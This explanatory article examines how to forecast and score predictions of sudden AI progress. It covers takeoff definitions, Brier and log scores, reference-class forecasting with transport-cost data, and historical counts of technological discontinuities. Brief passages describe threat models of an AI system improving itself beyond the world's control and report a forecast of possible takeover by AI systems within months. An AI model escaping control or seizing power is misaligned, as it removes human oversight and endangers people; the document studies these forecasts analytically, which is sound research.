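# Testing forecasts of discontinuous AI progress with reference classes and track records

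## What forecasts of sudden AI progress claim and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of discontinuous AI progress predict that AI will advance in a sudden leap, or that it will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. Researchers call this rise the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism. He argued that machines good enough at designing machines would build better ones, which would in turn build even better ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the case for a very rapid takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the best-known case for a gradual one in 2018.

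Nobody has yet observed a takeoff, so these forecasts can't be marked right or wrong, but the dispute over them has become pressing. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown.

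### Four claims that people run together

Sudden progress can mean either a doubled pace or a leap, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Suppose, for example, that some measure of AI ability has been rising 10 points a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| One-off jump in level | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
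| Lasting change of rate | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Smooth but very fast growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Surprise only (observers expected a halt at 40) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts a measure far above the extrapolated past trend, and counts the size of the advance in years of progress at the old rate. The jump in level is a discontinuity in this sense. After the jump, growth returns to 10 points a year.

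A trend break, or lasting change of rate, starts more modestly. In year 5 the measure is only 10 points above the old trend, but the gap widens every year after. An observer cannot tell from a single reading of 60 whether the pace has changed or there was only a small, one-time jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for lessons about AI, uses a rule of thumb in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It keeps the old trend as the best guess after one discontinuity, but counts two in a row as a new, faster trend. METR's estimate is a claim about a change of rate.

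In the smooth series the measure doubles every year from the start, so no year breaks the pattern, yet the last step alone adds 640 points. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerous to ski down. Most talk of an "intelligence explosion" describes this kind of smooth but rapid growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines the term as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the last, though it could feel much like one to people living through it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a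 naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. That condition turns a change of rate into explosive growth, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The last row of the table is identical to the first. Observers expected the measure to stall and were surprised when it carried on. A discontinuity is a property of the curve, whatever forecasters expected, so surprise and discontinuity can each occur without the other. A record-breaking bridge, for example, can hugely increase the longest span without surprising anyone, because it takes years to build in plain view. Lifland and colleagues call the present acceleration "very unexpected", and the most bullish of them had given even odds of AI that could replace top researchers before 2029. Their surprise counts against their earlier forecasts but does not show what shape the curve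 has.

The choice of measure can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a system's success rate on single steps rises by ten percentage points a year, from 50% to 90%. On a task that needs ten steps in a row to go right, its success rate would be 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and then 35%. Someone who tracks only the longer task would see almost no progress for three years and then a rapid rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found this pattern in language models. Abilities that seemed to emerge abruptly under all-or-nothing scoring improved smoothly when researchers scored the probabilities behind the answers.

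### Fast and slow takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Yudkowsky also expected the growth to happen in a single system, a scenario he called "FOOM" and others call hard takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes this system as improving itself until it outstrips the world's ability to control it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that once a system's improvements increase its ability to improve further, the process should either fizzle out or explode, and that the balance needed for a gentle climb was unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson also thought growth could be fast, with AI making the economy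 double within months, but he expected it to be spread over many projects.

Christiano defined takeoff speed by growth in world output rather than by elapsed time. Under his test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. If output never doubles in one year, there has been no takeoff of either kind. Output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If output in successive years is 100, 115, 135, 165, 205, 280, 400 and 800, takeoff is slow, because output doubles over the first four years and the first one-year doubling is the last step. If output is instead 100, 103, 106, 109, 113, 116, 119 and 240, takeoff is fast, because no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling.

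Anyone can run the test on old data. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for any doubling that was not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a second, less certain one that coincides with the start of agriculture.

The word "slow" is misleading here, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be the fastest economic growth in history. It may also arrive sooner than a fast one, since useful AI comes earlier and speeds up what follows. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano himself predicted in November 2026 very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover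 by AI systems within six to twelve months.

Output is also an indirect measure of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might barely affect the economy until it is about to transform it, so gradual technical progress would fail the test. A reply under the same post works out when this happens, assuming that AI output simply adds to human output, which is fixed at 1. If AI output starts at 1/81 and triples every year, total output runs 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. The first one-year doubling is the last step, and total output almost doubled in the four years before it. A little growth in human output would complete that four-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25, after growing by only about 12%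 in the previous four years. That takeoff is fast, although AI output grew along an unbroken exponential curve throughout. Christiano's test therefore distinguishes steep growth from slower growth but can't show whether there was a jump.

In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured capability more directly. His central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

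Some people who expect fast AI progress reject the word "discontinuity" for their view. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, says the key point is that different teams build systems in different ways and that some of those systems will start out on far steeper learning curves. One of them might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon without any break in its own curve. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by "discontinuity" she had always meant one system doing much better than the one before it. By that definition, Soares's scenario would be an enormous discontinuity. They disagree about how likely that scenario is, which was hard to see while they were using the word differently.

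### Why the claims are hard to test

Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but takeoff forecasters get no such feedback. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A takeoff may happen only once, and if it takes minutes to days, the outcome will come too late to help people decide which forecasters to believe.

A few years without a takeoff provide little evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster gives takeoff a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. The first forecast implies a 95% chance of five years without a takeoff, and the second implies a 59% chance. Five such years would favour the first forecast by a factor of only 1.6, which would barely change the view of anyone who had a reason to prefer the second.

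Vague terms make forecasts harder to score. "Human-level" has no agreed threshold, because AI systems exceed people at some tasks long before they match them at others. Capabilities could also rise quickly inside a laboratory before there is any sign of it in the economy, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Evidence from inside laboratories is hard for outsiders to check. METR could share its broad conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

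The rival camps also agree on a lot. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano as saying that nearly everyone in AI safety expects progress to have exploded by the time AI reaches human level, and that the argument is about what comes before. The forecasts for that earlier period overlap too. On the gradual view, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. On the rapid view, a feedback loop takes hold once AI does a large share of the research. A doubled pace of AI research in 2026 would fit both views. If one camp had given that observation a probability of 60% and the other 50%, seeing it would shift the odds toward the first camp by a factor of only 1.2. The more the two probabilities differ, the better the observation tests the views, but neither camp published many such probabilities in advance.

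In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two claims near the centre of the dispute: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that progress will keep accelerating after that. He considers the METR findings strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second.

### How to score a probability

Once forecasts resolve, they can be scored on standard measures such as calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can do well on one but not the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster assigns higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

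Two common scores reward both at once. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In both, lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

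Under both scores, forecasters can also expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Two invented forecasters, Anna and Boris, answer five yes-or-no questions about whether an event will happen. Two of the five events happen. Anna knows that events of this kind happen 40% of the time (their base rate), so she answers 40% every time. Boris studies each case.

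| Question | Outcome | Anna | Boris | Anna's Brier score | Boris's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happened | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Did not | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Did not | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Happened | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Did not | 40% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.08 |

On the logarithmic score, Anna averages 0.67 and Boris 0.27. Anna is perfectly calibrated, since she gave each event a 40% chance and 40% of them happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which two events to prepare for. Boris is less well calibrated, and his 60% on the fifth question was a poor forecast, but he distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't.

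The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Anna's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and Boris's is 0.08 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.08. Five questions are far too few for either record to mean much. To check whether events that someone gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, a scorer needs dozens of forecasts at about that level.

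Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score are hard to use for rare events. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% gets 0.0100. Both scores are close to zero, which is a perfect score, and they are almost identical even though the second forecaster called a real event impossible. The logarithmic score gives that forecaster an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A low Brier score on rare events means little until someone compares it with the score for always forecasting the base rate. Nobody knows the base rate for takeoff, so forecasts of it can't be compared in this way.

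The predicted event has not happened, and researchers have tried to work around this in three ways. Reference-class forecasting starts from how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases. Calibration training and expert elicitation focus on the forecasters, either by teaching them to give probabilities that match how often they are right or by testing them on questions with known answers before relying on their other judgments. Track-record scoring compares dated forecasts with what happened, using forecasts from tournaments, published scenarios and public bets such as the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

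## How reference-class forecasting works and how a class is chosen

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would still take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished, that the others had needed seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever taught from it. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence for the method. He was struck that Fox had known the history of the other teams but hadn't thought of it when he made his own estimate.

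Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of estimating. The inside view is an estimate based on the plan and details of the case at hand, and the outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why the inside view makes plans look too easy. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but a planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss each as unlikely.

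They proposed to combine the two views. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward their own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. The forecaster uses the class average when *r* is 0 and their own estimate when it is 1. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives the example of a planner who expects a railway to cost $4 billion when similar ones averaged $7 billion. If *r* is 0.6, the forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. When Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method in 1977, they noted that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

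### Flyvbjerg's procedure for construction projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure that officials could follow. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that, after inflation, railways cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

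The planner first picks a class that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. For the British government, Flyvbjerg grouped transport projects with statistically similar risks of overrun, which gave him 172 roads, 46 railways and 34 bridges and tunnels. Ranking the overruns in each class gives the distribution of outcomes. Among the roads, 40% overran by 10% or less, and 80% by 32% or less.

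Next, the planner places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg treats it as a typical member unless there is evidence that its managers estimate costs much better or worse than their predecessors did. Finally, the client decides how much risk of an overrun to accept, and the planner raises the estimate by the matching percentage, which Flyvbjerg calls an uplift.

| Class | Projects | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
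|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

In 2004, a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh became the first project to go through this procedure. Its promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, without adjusting for the route, the ground or the contractor. The project needed a budget of £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million for an 80% chance.

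In 2003, the British Treasury told officials to correct for optimism with data from past projects. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted government money for transport schemes had to take Flyvbjerg's uplifts into account. The uplifts applied only to estimates of construction costs made at the time of the decision to build. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, explains that he lacked the data to calculate uplifts for delays and benefits.

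### Whether the adjusted forecasts were more accurate

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change and finished before 2019. They cost 5% more than budgeted on average, compared with 38% in a Treasury study of 50 earlier projects. The comparison is rough because the earlier study covered public procurement in general and its project records no longer exist. Park therefore also looked at 68 American transport projects, whose planners had used simulations instead of reference classes. The American planners aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget, but 53% of their projects did, compared with 62% of the British projects against a target of 50%.

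The American shortfall is too large to put down to luck, but the British surplus could be luck. If each of the 39 British projects had an even chance of finishing within budget, 24 or more would do so about one time in ten.

Errors on individual roads were also large, even though the average overrun was small. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. An uplift can correct a bias that all roads share, but it can't show which road will miss its budget, because every road gets the same uplift. Anna's forecast of 40% for every question has the same weakness.

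Other tests of the method have had mixed results. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found most of them favourable. In data on 420 Turkish public buildings, the method improved cost forecasts, particularly before the design was complete. In another study, it beat two standard techniques only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for it because the existing forecasts were good enough. A long case study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement. For 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have prevented some bad investments but also rejected some dams worth building.

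Critics also dispute the theory behind reference-class forecasting. Peter Love and his colleagues argue that complexity and honest error explain overruns better than systematic optimism does, and that teams of estimators may cancel out one another's biases. Jeffrey Pinto objects that adding an uplift to an estimate compensates for overruns without identifying their cause. Others point out that sponsors who expect an uplift can submit a lower estimate.

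Flyvbjerg had argued in 2006 that honest error did not explain the overruns, because errors from poor data and models should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, and they did neither. This argument is only partly convincing. A project can cost three times its estimate but can't cost less than nothing, so honest errors could average well above zero. But if planners had been aiming for the median cost, this asymmetry alone would not explain why half the roads overran by more than 15%. Flyvbjerg accepts that strategic behaviour limits what the method can do, and he recommends independent audits, tight contracts and penalties for misleading forecasts.

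Reference-class forecasting depends more on whether planners' errors persist than on what causes them. An uplift calculated from past road projects works for the next one if planners make about the same errors as before, whether from optimism, dishonesty or bad luck.

### Comparing construction with AI takeoff

Construction has many completed cases, one agreed measure, a process that has stayed stable for decades, and records with fairly little selection bias. AI takeoff compares poorly on all four.

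Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so the reference class has to be made up of other events, such as sudden jumps in past technologies or earlier accelerations in economic growth. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, considers fewer than 20 cases too few even for ordinary transport projects. Size matters most for rare outcomes, since a class of 172 roads can show what happens to one road in ten but not to one in a thousand. Flyvbjerg himself warns that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that "lie outside all historical precedents", which would include a very fast takeoff.

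Choosing a measure is also a problem. For both roads and tunnels, a cost overrun is the actual cost divided by the estimate, minus one. But Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson each measure AI takeoff differently, and the same history can be fast on one measure and slow on another. Kahneman and Tversky suggested getting around this kind of difficulty by changing the quantity being compared. The costs of developing two different products may have nothing in common, but their percentage overruns can still be compared. AI Impacts similarly measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which puts bridges and AI systems on one scale but doesn't make bridges a good guide to AI.

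Cost forecasts did not improve over 70 years, so their past errors provide a stable base rate. AI research, by contrast, is changing while people try to forecast it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that frequencies from the years when people did nearly all the research may already be out of date.

Selection affects construction data as well. Park counted only completed projects, so the worst failures, which governments cancelled, are missing. If Fox had forgotten the teams that gave up, he would have said "seven to ten years" and left out the 40% chance of never finishing. People remember a dramatic jump in a past technology more easily than decades of steady improvement, so a list drawn from memory will contain too many jumps. Forecasters can also add bias when they choose the class. British officials fixed their classes in 2004 and applied them to projects whose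 costs nobody yet knew, but someone who picks a class for takeoff can usually see the forecast it will produce, and often already has an opinion about what it should be.

The method still has a weaker use. Kahneman and Tversky claimed only that knowing how similar cases turned out gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions. A class of past technologies can correct someone who wrongly assumed that sudden jumps do or don't happen, but the probability it gives shouldn't be trusted to within a few percentage points.

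### One event, many classes

Even with good data, the forecaster must decide which class an event belongs to. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that people can classify the same event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually see this as a problem for the theory that defines probability as frequency, and many consider it fatal. Hájek argues that the rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who treats probabilities as degrees of belief therefore still has to choose a class.

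Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the choice of reference class with a publisher predicting a book's sales. The class could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new one could sell more or fewer copies than any of them. All hardcover novels give a reliable distribution, but most of them have little in common with the book. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a study of 52 projects, where matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but left too few cases to rely on.

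The Edinburgh tram shows how much can depend on the class. Oxford Global Projects, which now maintains Flyvbjerg's database, enlarged the rail class from 46 projects to 355 for the British government in 2020, and also reported the 18 British ones separately. Applied to the tram's base cost of £255 million, the three classes give these budgets:

| Rail class | Projects | Budget for a 50% risk of overrun | Budget for a 20% risk |
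|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2004 | 46 | £357 million | £400 million |
| Worldwide, 2020 | 355 | £303 million | £408 million |
| British only, 2020 | 18 | £286 million | £428 million |

According to the 2004 class, the promoters' £320 million was too low for an even chance of covering the cost, but according to either of the 2020 classes it was more than enough. All these cases are railways, with the same measure and the same kind of planner, yet the median still shifted by £71 million.

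Statistical tests can help decide which projects belong in a reference class. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between the overruns of bridges and tunnels, so it kept them in one class. One test showed no significant difference between cost overruns on British and foreign roads, but three others showed a clear one. The consultants recommended a separate class for British roads, which was feasible because they had data on about 200 of them.

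*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that such tools work better when someone has many predictions to make at once. Statistics can then reduce the problem across the whole set, but they can't solve it for any single case, and takeoff is a single case. Suppose, with invented figures, that sudden jumps occurred in 2% of past technologies and in 40% of a much smaller class of economic transformations. A forecaster who weights the two classes equally arrives at 21%, while one who puts 90% of the weight on technologies arrives at about 6%. The whole difference comes from the weights, which, unlike the frequencies, didn't come from data.

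### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks that debates about AI have stretched the term "outside view" too far. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name. The list includes reference classes, but also extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it resembles science fiction. A forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra appears on both this list and his list for "inside view". He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

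Kokotajlo mainly worries that other practices called "the outside view" gain credibility from their association with reference classes. Park's results concern uplifts that officials computed from past projects, so they don't support someone who feels that AI forecasters are probably too excited and adds ten years by intuition. Kokotajlo also reports being told that people must use the outside view to understand a takeoff because nobody has seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs. He recommends replacing the term "outside view" with the name of the actual method, and he still favours reference classes where they exist.

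A reviewer of the essay replied that many items on the list are legitimate uses of the term, and that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" without giving up the words. Another commenter thought the two lists really do differ, because people taking the outside view look for patterns and treat them as evidence, while people taking the inside view look for mechanisms and causes. This commenter considered most of the practices broadly statistical, even when nobody has counted anything, but agreed that calling Robin Hanson's argument from past economic transitions an "outside view" had overstated its strength.

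The replies make a fair case for keeping the word, but they don't address Kokotajlo's worry about credibility. Even if extrapolating a trend and consulting a crowd are both statistical reasoning, each needs its own evidence that it works. The reviewer gave milder advice, which was to ask people which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own advice.

### Whether automated AI research is too new for any class

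Some people who expect a fast takeoff reject every past reference class. They argue that earlier technologies didn't do the research that improved them, so the history of bridges or aircraft has no bearing on AI. Kahneman and Tversky allowed for such an argument. They described some problems, such as predicting when a cure for leukaemia would be found, as "essentially unique", and thought that experts could only work from the details of the case.

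In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models the mechanism mathematically. AI progress feeds back into AI research in two ways. AI can do a larger share of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and each unit of computing power gets more done on the tasks AI already does, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. New ideas also get harder to find over time.

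Tadepalli estimates a return for each of the two channels. The return is roughly the number of times the channel's contribution doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or staff only if both returns are above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations.

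Bridge-building has no such loop, so the objection has some force. But the model also depends on the past, because Tadepalli took his inputs from recent trends in AI. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and the results vary with the rate used. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

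The usual reply is that advocates of most new technologies could have said the same, since every invention does something that earlier ones did not. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg calls the underlying error "uniqueness bias". Planners see their project as more singular than it is, conclude they have little to learn from other projects, and underestimate the risks.

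That reply is strongest for projects that are new only to the people planning them, such as a city's first metro. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that finding a class is harder when the technology itself is unfamiliar, and automated AI research is new everywhere. The reply is also a reference-class argument, with past claims of novelty as the class, so getting a probability from it would require counting how many of those claims turned out to be justified. Still, forecasters can sometimes work without direct precedents. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants, none of which exists yet, from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

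A forecaster can also combine a base rate with evidence about a mechanism. Suppose a class of past technologies suggests a 5% chance of a very fast takeoff, which is odds of 1 to 19. If new evidence is ten times as likely to appear when a fast takeoff is coming as when it is not, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. The bare claim that AI is different raises the odds almost not at all, because its advocates would make it either way. A precise measurement showing both of Tadepalli's returns well above 1 would raise them more. He calculates that learning the rate of efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

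## Counts of sudden jumps in the history of technology

The most thorough count of sudden jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020. Its researchers wanted a base rate for discontinuities in technology as a starting point for AI forecasts. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises, which gave them about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many suggestions had no usable data. The researchers completed 21 case studies, including bridges and superconductors, and measured 38 trends.

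### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a metric that stays flat for a century and then catches up with its old trend does not count as having jumped.

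AI Impacts counts any jump of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier data formed a clear trend and that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Many jumps are not robust. In 1874 the spire of St Nikolai in Hamburg raised the height of the tallest existing freestanding structure from 142 to 147 metres. The five-metre gain counts as a jump of more than 200 years because the average gain since 10,000 BC was about a centimetre a year, but AI Impacts did not consider the jump robust.

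| | All jumps of 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust | 100 years or more and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

One event can cause several jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, broke three overlapping height records, which is partly why ten events account for 14 large, robust jumps.

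The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers extend. They usually assume either linear growth, which adds the same amount every year, or exponential growth, which adds the same percentage. The last column below gives the size of each jump assuming exponential growth in every case.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead, according to AI Impacts | Years ahead of an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
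| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 416 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 203 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 101 |
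| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 524 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | 34 |

Five of the ten events fall below a hundred years in the last column. AI Impacts judged that a straight line was more likely to fit the trends behind those five, but some of the trends had only a handful of earlier points, so either curve could fit. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected that further checking might change the list by one or two events and would have been surprised by a change of more than three. Assuming exponential growth for every trend would change the list by more than three events.

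### How thresholds produce jumps

Before 1945, the power of the best explosive per unit of weight took more than eleven centuries to rise from 0.5 to 1.85 times that of TNT, or one doubling every 600 years. An early atomic bomb reached about 4,500 times, which is another 11 doublings, or nearly 7,000 years of progress at the old rate.

Grace lists several possible causes. Nuclear fission released a form of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a slightly smaller device may not explode at all. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the size of the possible jump may have attracted the money. Most physicists didn't think such weapons were plausible until about 1939, and there was little reason to spend small sums each year on something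 that clearly needed a huge sum.

Yudkowsky has also compared AI with nuclear physics. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that his analogy is to a pile of fissile material that goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds a little more. The jump in the power of weapons is a different event, so it is not evidence for his analogy.

The transatlantic telegraph shows how much the choice of measure matters. Until 1858, the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first cable worked for only about a month, and it took 16 hours to send 98 words. For anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was faster. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, which put the cable 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend, but a measure based on long reports would have shown no jump.

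Other jumps happened because a technology had to reach a threshold on one measure before its progress on another could affect a record. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but early aircraft could cover only a few hundred feet. Aircraft improved gradually for the next 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Then in 1919 a modified bomber with enough range crossed without stopping, flying about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

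An intercontinental ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so, like a thrown ball, it needs a minimum speed to cover a given distance. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots, and the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series flew at 288 knots. The first missile to make the crossing would break the record by a huge margin unless aircraft had become far faster by then. Grace argues that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

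AI could have thresholds of the same kind, such as the reliability a system needs to finish a long task. A forecaster who can identify such a threshold and knows how quickly systems are approaching it has better evidence than a base rate.

### Famous advances that were not jumps

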